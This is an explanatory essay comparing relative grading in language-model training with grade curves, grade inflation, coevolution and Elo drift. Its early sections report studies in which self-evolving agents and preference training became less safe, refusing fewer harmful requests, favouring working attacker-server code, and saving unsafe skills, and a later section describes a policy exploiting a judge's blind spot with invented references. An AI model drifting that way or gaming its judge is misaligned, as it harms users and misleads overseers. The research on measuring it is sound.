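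$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

The first term is large when the chosen and rejected answers have similar representations, and the second subtracts the chosen answer's similarity to itself. For filtering, Razin and colleagues adjust the score for length, because the unadjusted score tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer.

Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that directly makes the chosen answer more likely. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked equally well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. The filter mainly removes pairs in which both answers are refusals or neither is, although it doesn't use refusal labels.

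A developer who has labels can remove pairs in which both answers are unacceptable. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, label each answer separately before pairing any. If the documents supplied with a legal question don't contain the answer, declining beats any attempt to answer, and two attempts tie. They discard ties, so a question of this kind produces no pairs if no model declines. Discarding ties left 1,220 pairs out of 3,600 possible comparisons. But where the documents do contain the answer, a partly supported answer can beat an unsupported one even though neither is good enough.

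### Safety over repeated rounds

Several recent experiments measured safety before and after a system improved itself. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call the harmful changes "misevolution". They first studied models that train themselves by setting and solving coding problems, with a program checking their solutions. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B this way for 200 steps and tested them on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses fell gradually in both.

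Training on one skill probably made the models less safe because it never exercised safe behavior. The training problems contained nothing explicitly harmful, so the models weren't learning to prefer the least harmful of several bad answers. Additional safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Shao and colleagues also tested two agents that improved without changing the model's weights. One summarized lessons from its earlier programming work and reused them. The other revised its workflow, the sequence of steps in which it used the model. The researchers gave both agents 160 requests for malicious code, then tried to reverse the decline in safety with a short instruction. They told the first agent to treat its memories only as references and the second to consider safety when combining answers.

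| What the agent changed | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, 3 rounds | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, 3 rounds | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, 20 rounds | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, 20 rounds | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result comes closest to relative grading. The final workflow generated three answers and combined them into one. The researchers saw the combining step favour detailed answers even when they were more harmful. In one case, it favoured working code for contacting an attacker's server over code that only printed a message. If each answer independently had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals 4.8% of the time. A step that produced a refusal only when all three answers were refusals would therefore have a refusal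 rate close to the observed 5.6%. The three answers probably weren't independent, so other changes to the workflow may have contributed.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports similar declines in safety. After an agent using Qwen3-14B stored lessons from ordinary web tasks, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 62.0% to 73.0% on one test and from 20.4% to 29.0% on another. The rate barely changed on a third test.

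*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) studied agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills. Performance on harmless tasks improved in 15 of 21 settings, but harm on malicious tasks increased in 17. An agent can save an unsafe step along with the useful procedure from a successful run. Like the memory experiments, the study shows that selecting for success can reduce safety, but it doesn't test whether relative grading is the cause.

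### Safety training on a model's own answers

Repeatedly training a model on its own answers can also improve its safety if an outside judge scores the answers for safety. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, ran 15 rounds of such training on four models of one to two billion parameters. In each round, other models wrote new attacks based on the ones that had worked, and the model in training wrote several answers to each attack. Two fixed judges scored the answers for safety and helpfulness, and the model then trained on pairs of answers, with 99% of the weight on safety.

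Safety improved by 41.2% on a set of attack tests and by 35.0% on a broader benchmark. The models were also safer than ones trained on a human-labelled dataset up to 11 times as large. But the researchers had first removed the models' existing safety training by fine-tuning them on 15,582 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The gains are therefore relative to an unusually unsafe starting point, and don't show that the method would make an already safe model safer.

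In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sources of training pairs. They trained six models with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts and changed only where the answers came from. In one version, a model wrote several answers and an outside reward model chose the best and worst. In the other versions below, the reward model chose from the answers of 11 models, people labelled the pairs, or an answer from GPT-4o was always preferred to the model's own. The table shows how often responses to 100 attack prompts received GPT-4o's worst harmfulness rating.

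| Model | Own answers | Answers from 11 models | Human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 25% | 52% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27% | 30% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 39% | 41% | 66% |

Training on a model's own answers gave the lowest rate for all six models, although some of the differences are too small to mean much with 100 prompts. But when the researchers searched the responses for typical refusal phrases, using the pool of 11 models did better for five of the six and tied for the other. Models trained on their own answers seem to have given fewer of the most harmful responses without refusing more often.

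Pairing GPT-4o's answers with a model's own probably failed because the two sets of answers differ in style. A simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. The model could reduce the loss by learning to write like GPT-4o, without becoming safer. A version that used human-chosen answers had the same problem, and matching the answers' length or relevance or cleaning up their formatting didn't solve it.

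Razin and colleagues also used pairs of a model's own answers, but their models became less safe. Their models usually refused already, so most pairs contained two refusals, which may explain the different result. Wang and colleagues started from models with less safety training and compared the best and worst of several answers, which probably differed more in safety. Together, the results suggest that a useful pair differs clearly in safety but not much in style.

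### Which results isolate relative grading

Razin and colleagues' experiment with same-label pairs comes closest to showing that relative grading reduced safety, because it shows that ranking two answers of the same kind can be enough to make a model refuse less. But it covers only one stage of DPO-style training, where the loss ignores the two answers' total probability. Wang and colleagues used DPO in every version, so their experiment isolates the effect of the answers' source, not the effect of ranking them. Shao and colleagues did not test grading against a fixed standard.

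The best controlled test for GRPO concerns correctness. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the group average with a constant baseline of 0 or 1 while training on science questions. With a baseline of 0, the model learned only from correct answers, and with a baseline of 1, only from wrong ones. Both versions did about as well as ordinary GRPO, with either 8 or 1,024 training questions. This fits the earlier proof that subtracting the average doesn't change what a fixed judge rewards.

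Grading within a group does not always make a model less safe, either. *SafeEvolve* (2026) used GRPO as a comparison method for training agents, and GRPO improved some safety measures but made the agents much less useful with tools.

A direct test for safety would be to train two copies of one model on the same prompts with the same judge. One copy would learn from win rates within each group, and the other from whether each answer met a fixed safety threshold. The researchers would then count harmful answers after every round, including on prompts that the model almost never refuses at the start.

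## Curves, standards and grade inflation in education

Schools and exam boards were choosing between relative and absolute marking long before language models existed, and their records show how each can go wrong.

The American psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the distinction to a wide audience in 1963. During the Second World War he had tested trainees for bomber crews by comparing each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees. That suited the military, which had few places and wanted the best candidates. Glaser later worked on programmed instruction, in which students master one small step before starting the next. The course writers revised their material until almost every student learned it, so the scores bunched near the maximum. As W. James Popham recounts in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), ranking near-perfect scores was pointless, so Glaser proposed comparing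 each score with a description of the skill instead. GRPO has the same problem when all the answers in a group are equally good.

Ranking people and measuring what they have learned require different questions. Test makers who want to rank people favour questions that about half of them get right, because these spread the scores out most. A question that everyone gets right adds nothing to a ranking, even if it covers the most important part of the course. Popham and his colleague T. R. Husek argued in 1969 that a test of what students have learned doesn't need to spread the scores out.

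### The criterion is a skill, not a pass mark

Glaser took the word "criterion" in "criterion-referenced" from older work on testing, where it meant the real behaviour that a test should predict, such as how quickly and accurately an employee works a cash register. People often take it to mean the pass mark. Popham gives the example of a spelling test that samples a list of 250 hard words. A student who spells 90% of the sample correctly has probably mastered about 90% of the list. This result is criterion-referenced without any pass mark. The school can decide separately that 90% counts as proficient. The same score might put the student at the 30th percentile or the 98th, depending on how well others did.

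Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, traces the confusion over the word "criterion" to a popular 1962 handbook by Robert Mager, which told teachers to state a minimum acceptable performance for every objective. Popham and Husek then combined Mager's vocabulary with Glaser's and defined the criterion as a "performance standard". Popham admits that he and Husek left the meaning unclear, though he finds the same ambiguity in Glaser's article.

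A pass mark is much harder to justify than a description of a skill. Glass cites two reading-test questions that asked second-grade pupils to recognize a word containing "ir". When the choices were "goal", "girl" and "grill", 88% of pupils found "girl", but only 56% found "firm" among "firm", "form" and "farm". A pass mark of eight out of ten would be easy to reach with questions like the first and hard with questions like the second, although both test the same skill. Glass concludes that experts can only set such pass marks arbitrarily. A developer who chooses a minimum score for a model's answers, as CoRPO requires, faces the same problem, because the meaning of a score of 8 depends on the questions and the judge.

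### Comparing students with their own past work

Ipsative assessment compares a student's work with the same student's earlier work. The name comes from the Latin *ipse*, "self", as Martínez-Arboleda explains. If one student goes from 35 marks to 50 and another from 90 to 88, the first does better under ipsative assessment, and the second does better under the other two kinds.

Ipsative assessment compares students' work with their own earlier work. Gwyneth Hughes, who studies the method, argued in a lecture at the University of Greenwich for using it alongside competitive assessment, replacing only part of it. A student who has improved to 50 may still not be ready to practise medicine, so there is good reason to keep other forms of assessment. Ipsative comparisons also depend on the marker applying the same standard each time. If the marker becomes ten marks more generous between two essays,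 every student's improvement looks ten marks larger than it is.

Developers make an ipsative comparison when they test a new model against its previous version. As the earlier example of circular preferences showed, a model can keep winning such comparisons without making any progress.

### What a curve hides

Grading on a curve means giving each grade to a fixed share of a class or year group. Suppose the marks on an exam are normally distributed, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15. If the top 10% get an A, the lowest A is about 69. The next year, every student does ten marks better. The lowest A rises to about 79, so a student with 72 marks, who would have got an A the year before, now gets a B.

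The table compares this curve with a fixed boundary of 69 marks.

| | Average quality of the work | Average mark given | A grades with a fixed boundary | A grades on a curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50 | 50 | 10% | 10% |
| Students do 10 marks better | 60 | 60 | 27% | 10% |
| Students do 10 marks worse | 40 | 40 | 3% | 10% |
| Same work, but marking is 10 marks more generous | 50 | 60 | 27% | 10% |
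| Students do 10 marks worse, and marking is 10 marks more generous | 40 | 50 | 10% | 10% |

The fourth row shows grade inflation, which happens when marks are absolute and the marker's standard drifts. A curve stops the inflation, but it also hides the real changes in the second and third rows. The fixed boundary shows those changes, but without outside evidence nobody can tell the second row from the fourth, or the last row from the first.

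### Did A-levels ever have quotas?

England has struggled with this choice for decades in its A-levels, the exams that most university applicants take at 18. Tes' *The (g)old standard* gives the usual history, in which A-levels began as pass-or-fail exams and later had letter grades set on a curve. The top 10% of candidates got an A, the next 15% a B, then 10% a C, 15% a D and 20% an E, so 70% passed every year. *A level results*, an explainer from the exam board AQA, dates these quotas to 1963–1987.

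Newton (2011), in *A level pass rates and the enduring myth of norm-referencing*, argues that the A level quotas never existed. The percentages came from a 1960 official report, which recommended them only as a rough guide. Pass rates varied over time and between exam boards, which quotas would have prevented. Between 1960 and 1986, the Cambridge board's pass rate rose from 71% to 74% in physics, from 58% to 74% in biology and from 73% to 91% in Latin. In 1980, 68% of its geography candidates passed, compared with 48% at another board.

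The boards followed a rule of thumb, which Newton calls the Similar Cohort Adage: if the candidates haven't changed much, the pass rate shouldn't either. One board wrote in 1951 that it kept its percentages roughly constant only if a subject had many hundreds of candidates, they came from a wide area, and there was no reason to think the kind of candidate was changing.

Newton's figures rule out a strict quota for each exam, but the usual history has some basis. The national pass rate stayed close to 70% from the early 1960s to the early 1980s, which is roughly what a quota would have produced. There was also a reform in 1987, though it was smaller than an end to quotas. The 1960 percentages had made grade C so narrow that a small marking error could turn a B into a D. From 1987, examiners set the boundaries for B and E and divided the marks between them into three equal parts.

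### How a standard gets from one year to the next

Newton calls the English system attainment-referencing. Examiners try to give an A for the same overall level of work as the year before, without a list of skills that every A candidate must show. In *Maintaining Standards*, a later report for the exams regulator Ofqual, Newton illustrates this with an imaginary exam. If this year's paper turns out four marks easier than last year's for weaker candidates, the lowest mark for an E rises from 60 to 64.

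It is hard to know that the paper was four marks easier. Senior examiners compare this year's scripts with scripts at the grade boundaries in earlier years, but their judgement isn't precise, so the boards also use candidates' results in earlier exams to predict how many should get each grade. For A-levels, the earlier exams are GCSEs, which pupils take at 16.

Newton reports a general feeling in the industry that examiners contributed to decades of rising grades by giving candidates the benefit of the doubt. When two boundary marks look equally plausible, choosing the lower one is kinder. Suppose examiners therefore set the boundary one mark too low every other year, never err in the other direction, and 1% of candidates are on each mark. After 20 years, an extra 10% of candidates would pass with the same quality of work. No single decision looks lenient, but the errors add up because each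 year's examiners start from the boundary their predecessors lowered. Errors add up in the same way when developers measure a model's KL penalty from the previous round's model instead of the original.

Newton says the boards now rely more on predictions and less on examiners as a result. That makes inflation less likely but moves the system closer to a curve.

### Comparable outcomes

When the government changes a syllabus, results usually drop because teachers don't yet know the new material or style of question. Results then recover over several years, a pattern that Newton calls the Sawtooth Effect. Strict attainment-referencing would give the first students lower grades for something that wasn't their fault. The exam boards instead aim for "comparable outcomes", meaning that students as a group should get the grades they would have got under the old syllabus. Ofqual's *Setting GCSE,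 AS and A Level Grade Standards* (2015) traces this policy to a utilitarian argument that it is the fairest way to treat most candidates.

Comparable outcomes resembles a curve, but it adjusts for changes in who takes the exam. Suppose that last year half the candidates had strong GCSEs and half had weak ones, and that 50% of the first group and 10% of the second got an A, or 30% overall. If 60% of this year's candidates have strong GCSEs, the boards predict that 34% will get an A and set the grade boundary to match. But if teaching improves between GCSE and A-level, the prediction doesn't change, so the share of As doesn't rise even though candidates have learned more.

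Teachers have complained about this. In Tes' *Is there no way up for results?*, one teacher asks why the country honours athletes for winning more medals but suspects schools of cheating when their results improve. In response to a common version of the complaint, Newton says that Ofqual requires comparable outcomes only during a reform and for a couple of years afterwards. In other years, examiners may recommend more high grades than the predictions suggest. But he concedes that they need a persuasive justification and often have only their own judgement of the scripts.

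Marks can also rise without a matching rise in what students know. Teachers may notice that the right answer to a multiple-choice question tends to be the longest, or stop teaching topics that never come up in exams. This is the closest thing in schools to a policy exploiting a fixed judge, and a perfectly consistent marker wouldn't prevent it.

### The National Reference Test

Ofqual has commissioned a National Reference Test since 2017 to separate real improvement from drift. A sample of 15- and 16-year-olds takes it each February and March, in either English or maths. Ofqual's *The National Reference Test teachers and headteachers guide* describes it as a "no-stakes" test without individual results, so schools have little reason to coach pupils for it. The test is meant to inform GCSE grade boundaries.

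According to Ofqual's *The 2026 National Reference Test* (2026), pupils had gradually got slightly better at maths but not at English. Ofqual therefore told the exam boards to take the test into account when they set some of the GCSE maths grade boundaries. The share of 16-year-olds with a grade 7 or above (out of 9) in maths rose by 0.8 percentage points. Ofqual's *GCSE, Level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) calls this "a direct reflection of stronger student attainment". The reference test supports that, but the GCSE results aren't separate evidence for it, because the boards took the test into account when setting grades.

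A-levels have no reference test like the one for GCSE maths. The share of A-level maths entries with an A or A* (a higher grade introduced in 2010) rose from 41.6% in 2025 to 42.1% in 2026. Ofqual's *A level and Level 3 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) reasons that the standard was unchanged, so the students must have been slightly stronger. This is plausible, but it depends on the exam boards having held the standard steady, which nothing outside the grading system confirms as directly as a reference test would.

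### Grades in the pandemic

The government cancelled the exams in 2020 and 2021 because of COVID-19. In 2020, Ofqual first used an algorithm that combined teachers' rankings of their students with each school's past results. This was close to grading each school on its own curve, so an outstanding student at a school with a weak record could lose a top grade. The algorithm put about 39% of A-level grades below the teachers' assessments. After protests, the government let students keep the teachers' grades if these were higher, and in 2021 only the teachers' grades counted.

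The table gives the share of A-level entries in England with an A or A*.

| Year | How candidates got their grades | A or A* |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020 | Teachers' assessments or the algorithm, whichever was higher | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' assessments | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with deliberately generous boundaries | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, with a return towards the 2019 standard | 26.5% |
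| 2024 | Exams | 27.6% |
| 2025 | Exams | 28.2% |
| 2026 | Exams | 28.3% |

Grades rose sharply when teachers had to assess their own students. Teachers often predicted how students would do on a good day, and there was no common exam to limit their optimism. The students had missed months of school, so they were unlikely to have improved that much. Ofqual then brought grades back down in two steps.

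The figure hasn't fully returned to its 2019 level, which the Education Policy Institute's *Level 3 results day 2026* (2026) also puts at 25.2%. The Independent reported that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said in 2025 that the standard had stayed constant since 2023 and credited the 2025 rise to a "smaller, smarter cohort". The University of Buckingham's *A Level Prospects 2025* (2025) suggests that the 2024 rise may have had a different cause: the candidates took their GCSEs in 2022, when those grades were still inflated, which may have raised the predictions for their A-levels. Newton's account of the method casts some doubt on this, because the boards rescale GCSE results before using them so that inflation doesn't carry over. Still, a system that uses one set of grades to anchor another could pass on an error in this way.

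### How every state came to be above average

A norm-referenced score can also mislead if the norm group is out of date. In 1987, John Cannell, a doctor in West Virginia, reported that all 50 US states were claiming above-average results on national tests for elementary schools. This was possible because the states were comparing their pupils with a sample of pupils who had taken the test years earlier, rather than with each other's.

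A small yearly rise in scores is enough to produce this result. If the norm group averaged 50 marks, with a standard deviation of 15, and the average then rises by one mark a year, after seven years the average pupil is at the 68th percentile of the old group. An old norm group works like a fixed opponent, so it can show change over time, which a curve cannot. The mistake was to call the old group's average "the national average", which implied a comparison with today's pupils.

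Old norms explained only part of Cannell's finding. Schools also often used the same test for years, and teachers learned what was on it. Daniel Koretz and colleagues (1991) studied a large school district that had switched to a new test. Scores fell sharply in the first year and recovered over the next few. But a sample of pupils who took the old test at the end of that period did much worse on it than earlier pupils had, so the district had mostly replaced skill at the old test with skill at the new one.

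### Grade inflation in American universities

University lecturers usually set and mark their own exams, with no outside board to keep the standard fixed. In *Where A Is Ordinary*, Stuart Rojstaczer and Christopher Healy (2012) collected records from a wide range of American colleges and found that A's made up about 15% of grades in 1960, 31% in 1988 and 43% by the end of the 2000s.

Grades may have risen because lecturers became more lenient or because students got better. The second explanation is more plausible at universities that have become harder to get into. Jeffrey Denning and colleagues (2022) compared these explanations at a public liberal arts college that had kept some of its final exams the same. Students with the same exam score got higher grades in later years, which points to leniency. The researchers also found in national data that changes in the students explained little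 of the rise in grades.

Incentives help explain why lecturers would become lenient. A low grade takes effort to defend, and students may avoid a strict lecturer's courses or give them poor ratings. In 2004, Wellesley College told departments to keep average grades in most introductory and intermediate courses at or below a B+. Kristin Butcher and colleagues (2014) compared the departments that had to lower their grades with those that already complied. The departments that had to lower grades lost students, and their professors' ratings fell. A lecturer who raises standards alone therefore risks losing students and getting worse ratings, which may be why Harvard's grading committee described inflation as a collective-action problem.

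Studies of lenient grading mostly suggest that it does some harm. Philip Babcock (2010) compared classes in the same course with the same instructor, and estimated that students would study about half as much when they expected an average grade of A as when they expected a C. A 2025 study of American high schools by Denning and colleagues found that when teachers generally gave higher grades than test scores justified, their students later had lower test scores and earnings. But teachers who were lenient only about passing helped more students finish high school, so the effect seems to depend on where in the grading scale the leniency falls.

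### Limits on A grades

In 2004, Princeton's faculty set a target that no more than 35% of the grades in each department's undergraduate courses should be A-minus or higher. The share across the university fell from about 47% to a little over 40%, but never reached the target. A review found that students mistook the targets for quotas and felt that they were competing with one another, and the faculty dropped the policy in 2014. Much of the fall in grades came while the faculty was still discussing the policy, so the attention to grading may have lowered grades more than the numerical target did.

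Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports that A's (not counting A-minuses) made up two-thirds of letter grades at Harvard College. In 15 years, the median grade average at graduation rose from 3.56 to 3.83 out of 4. The student handbook reserves an A for "extraordinary distinction". Rinard (2026) reports in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that the share of A's in philosophy rose from 30% to 66% in ten years. By the Similar Cohort Adage, that increase is far too fast for better students to be the main reason.

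In October 2025, Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, published a report that called for Harvard to restore a working grading system. A faculty committee proposed a cap on A's in February 2026, and in May the faculty voted on three measures:

| Measure | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit A's in each course to 20% of students plus four | 458 | 201 | Approved |
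| Use students' average percentile rank for honours and prizes instead of their grade average | 498 | 157 | Approved |
| Add a "satisfactory plus" grade for courses that opt out of the cap | 292 | 364 | Rejected |

Courses can still opt out by grading all students as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. CBS News' *Harvard will cap number of A grades awarded* reports that the cap takes effect in autumn 2027 and that Harvard will reassess it after three years. Claybaugh has urged lecturers to follow the cap a year early.

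The extra four A's make the limit much looser in small classes. A seminar of ten students can have six A's, a class of 20 can have eight, and a lecture course with 150 students can have 34. At a faculty meeting in March, the committee's chair predicted that about 35% of grades would be A's, roughly the same share as in 2011. Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences' *FAS Faculty Meeting (March 3, 2026)* (2026) also records the committee's argument for a binding rule. One member said that informal appeals tend to have small, temporary and uneven effects, and that junior lecturers are most at risk if they tighten their grading alone.

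Harvard's policy applies a curve only to the top grade. It doesn't limit A-minuses, which the handbook defines by "full mastery", so an A-minus can still reflect an absolute standard. Rinard says this creates a practical problem, because her exams have to be hard enough to single out the few who can get an A, but everyone who does truly excellent work should still get an A-minus. If lecturers become lenient, grade inflation could also shift to the A-minus and make it the usual grade.

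The Harvard Crimson's editorial board argues in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that a common standard doesn't require a common distribution of grades. Advanced courses such as Mathematics 55 attract only exceptional students, and a cap makes them compete for a limited number of A's. The percentile rank has the same weakness, since an average student in such a course ranks in the middle. Some music and theatre courses are responding to the cap by replacing impressionistic marking with more concrete measures of performance, according to The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to ‘Nudge’* (2026). Others may drop letter grades. Yale was considering its own cap in November 2026, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026).

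### Where the parallel with models fails

Like grading on a curve, GRPO doesn't measure how good a whole group is. But GRPO's advantages also change the policy that will write the next answers. If a lecturer gives an A to the least bad essay in a weak class, next year's students don't inherit that essay's faults. In GRPO training, the least bad answer becomes more likely in the next group, and over repeated rounds a rare fault can spread until it appears in most answers.

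Students also don't mark their own exams. Teachers in England came closest to this in 2020 and 2021, when they assessed students whose success mattered to them, but a teacher's marking didn't change because a student had learned to write differently. In self-rewarding, the same model writes and judges the answers, and the *Meta-Rewarding* experiments showed that training it only to write them can also change how it judges them.

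A general rise in marks is the main worry in education, because employers and universities use grades to judge individual students. In GRPO, a uniform rise in scores cancels out, and the harm comes from changes in ranking and from scores that bunch together at the top. Harvard's grades have bunched in the same way and no longer separate the best work from good work.

Exam boards can be suspicious when results jump, because hundreds of thousands of teenagers rarely become much better at maths in a single year. This is their most useful rule, but it has no counterpart in training, where a policy is supposed to change quickly. When a policy's scores jump after a round of training, the developer can't tell from the size of the jump whether the answers improved or the judge became more lenient.

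## Measuring real progress when scores are relative

A developer can separate better answers from a more lenient judge by saving some old answers and a copy of the old judge. Both judges then score the old and new answers to the same prompts. Here are invented average scores out of 10 from before and after a round of self-rewarding:

| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 6.0 | 6.5 |
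| New judge | 6.9 | 7.6 |

A chart of progress would show a rise from 6.0 to 7.6, or 1.6 points. But the old judge gives the new answers only 0.5 more than the old ones. The new judge gives the old answers 0.9 more than the old judge did, and since those answers haven't changed, this part is leniency. The remaining 0.2 is extra credit that the new judge gives only to the new answers:

$$\underbrace{1.6}_{\text{apparent gain}}=\underbrace{0.5}_{\text{better answers}}+\underbrace{0.9}_{\text{leniency}}+\underbrace{0.2}_{\text{new judge, new answers only}}$$

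The last part is ambiguous. The new judge may recognize improvements that the old one missed, or the policy and the judge may have drifted towards the same preferences. It could also be noise. If each part varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.2. *Meta-Rewarding* measured only the leniency, by having successive judges score the original model's answers.

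If the judges give only comparisons, the developer can measure how often the new answers beat the old ones under each judge. If the new answers win 55% of the time under the old judge and 70% under the new one, much of the apparent progress comes from the change of judge.

The test fails if both judges have the same blind spot. Suppose the policy has learned to add invented references, which neither judge checks. An outside examiner who does check them might give the old answers 6.0 and the new ones 5.2. The 0.5 points that seemed to come from better answers would then have come from exploiting the blind spot. This is a serious risk in self-rewarding, where the new judge is a further-trained version of the old one.

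### Programs that evolve against each other

Researchers who evolve computer programs faced a similar problem in the 1990s. In coevolution, two populations of programs, such as simulated predators and prey, compete, and the winners leave slightly altered copies. If both sides improve equally fast, the predators catch as many prey as before and the scores stay flat. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place.

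Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller (1995) proposed saving the best program from every generation and playing each one against the best opponents from all earlier generations. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, explain how to read the resulting grid, in which the shade of each square shows the result of one contest. If programs improve steadily, they beat older opponents by wider margins, so the shade changes smoothly. If the populations cycle regularly, programs beat some past generations and lose to others, which produces diagonal bands.

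Real grids are often harder to read. Of 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and none had regular bands. The other ten had an irregular tartan pattern, which some researchers had interpreted as cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors and showed that random drift can produce the same pattern. Contests with ancestors are therefore more useful for confirming steady progress than for finding out why it is missing.

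Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack (2001) studied such failures in games so simple that the true quality of every program is known. In the basic game, which Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, sets out, each program is just a number $x$, and larger is better. Its score is the share of $\mu$ sampled opponents $s_i$ that have smaller numbers:

$$f(x)=\frac1\mu\sum_{i=1}^{\mu}\mathbf{1}[x>s_i].$$

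The average score is about one half whether both populations have numbers between 20 and 30 or between 70 and 80, so both can stay mediocre while their scores look normal.

If one population's numbers are between 60 and 70 and the other's are between 20 and 30, every program in the first scores 1 and every program in the second scores 0. Selection then can't favor better programs within either population, as in a GRPO group with equal rewards. But the programs keep changing at random, and if most changes are harmful, the stronger population gets worse until the two overlap again. The scores then return to normal, even though the programs are worse than before.

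In another of Watson and Pollack's games, each program is a pair of numbers. When two programs meet, only the number on which they are closer counts, and the higher value wins. Suppose the best programs of four generations are as follows:

| Generation | Program | Against the previous generation | Against generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 5) | – | – |
| 2 | (1, 6) | Wins | Wins |
| 3 | (2, 4) | Wins | Loses |
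| 4 | (3, 1) | Wins | Loses |

Every program beats its predecessor, but the fourth is worse than the first on both numbers.

### Archives of past opponents

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew (1997) made past opponents part of the selection process. Their "hall of fame" keeps the best program from every generation, and new programs play a sample of these as well as their current rivals. In the example above, the third and fourth programs would lose points for losing to the first. This rewards programs for keeping old skills. But as the hall of fame grows, recent opponents make up less of it, so there is less pressure to deal with new strategies.

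A program that beats its own ancestors also won't necessarily beat other opponents. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, describe an experiment in which Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano evolved predators and prey with and without a hall of fame. With it, newer programs beat their ancestors more reliably, but in some conditions they lost to programs that had evolved without it. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend contests between programs from separate runs. For a language model, the opponents would include models with a different training history.

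Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish progress against current rivals, past rivals and new ones. They report that experiments of this kind hadn't shown long-term progress against new rivals, and that cycling was the most common result. Self-play has worked much better in games such as Go, where programs that trained against themselves have beaten the best human players. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a program can't win by exploiting a flaw in the judge.

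In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack argue that saving only the best program from each generation can hide failures in the rest of the population. They instead compare the whole newest population with the oldest saved one, using the same saved opponents for both. This takes far more contests than saving only the best programs. With 100 generations and 20 programs on each side, playing every program on one side against every program on the other takes 4 million contests, though saving only every tenth generation cuts this to 40,000. Similarly, a developer who saves only a model's highest-scoring answers from each round won't notice if the typical answer gets worse.

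### Why Elo ratings drift

Developers often use Elo ratings, which come from chess, to rank models. If a player has a rating lead of $d$ points, the expected score $E$ and the new rating $R'$ after a game are

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}},\qquad R'=R+K(S-E),$$

where $S$ is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and $K$ determines how much one game counts. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%. This is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale, so only differences between ratings matter. If two players have the same $K$, one gains exactly as many points as the other loses. If all players improve equally, their ratings stay the same.

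Ratings can also fall when nobody gets worse. Suppose a newcomer starts at 1400 but plays at a 1600 level. On the way to 1600, the newcomer takes about 200 points from opponents, who are then underrated and take points from others. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, a report on the ratings of the international chess federation FIDE, blames this process for years of deflation. Low-rated players lost the most, so rating gaps overstated differences in skill. Players with a 200-point lead were scoring only 68%, and players rated 1000 and 2000 performed as if they were about 600 points apart. In an earlier report with the same title, Sonas (2023) estimated that about 110 million points were missing from the system.

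FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time increase for all players rated between 1000 and 2000. Under the formula Sonas proposed, a player rated 1500 gained about 200 points without playing any better. Anyone who compares ratings from before and after March 2024 has to allow for this.

A fixed standard lets us compare different periods. Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth (2011) used a chess engine to measure the errors in games by players with various ratings. A reader's comment on Quality Chess' *Inflation or a Golden Era* quotes their finding that players with the same rating were about equally skilled in all three periods they studied. They concluded that there had been little or no rating inflation and that "if anything there has been deflation". Most of the deflation that Sonas describes came later.

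A developer can keep a frozen language model as an opponent and fix its rating at 1000. A model that beats it 76% of the time is then rated 1200, and a later one that beats it 85% of the time is rated about 1300. These ratings are comparable as long as the prompts and the judge also stay the same.

A single opponent stops being useful once new models nearly always beat it. The expected win rate is 99.0% with an 800-point Elo lead and 99.7% with a 1,000-point lead, and measuring that difference reliably would take thousands of matches. Developers therefore need several frozen opponents of different strengths, and should add stronger ones while the old ones still win sometimes.

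### Common questions and reference scripts

Exam boards can link two versions of a test by putting some of the same questions in both, a method known as equating through common items. Suppose the average marks in two years are as follows:

| | First year | Second year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common questions (out of 20) | 12 | 13 | 4 |
| Other questions (out of 50) | 30 | 34 | 10 |

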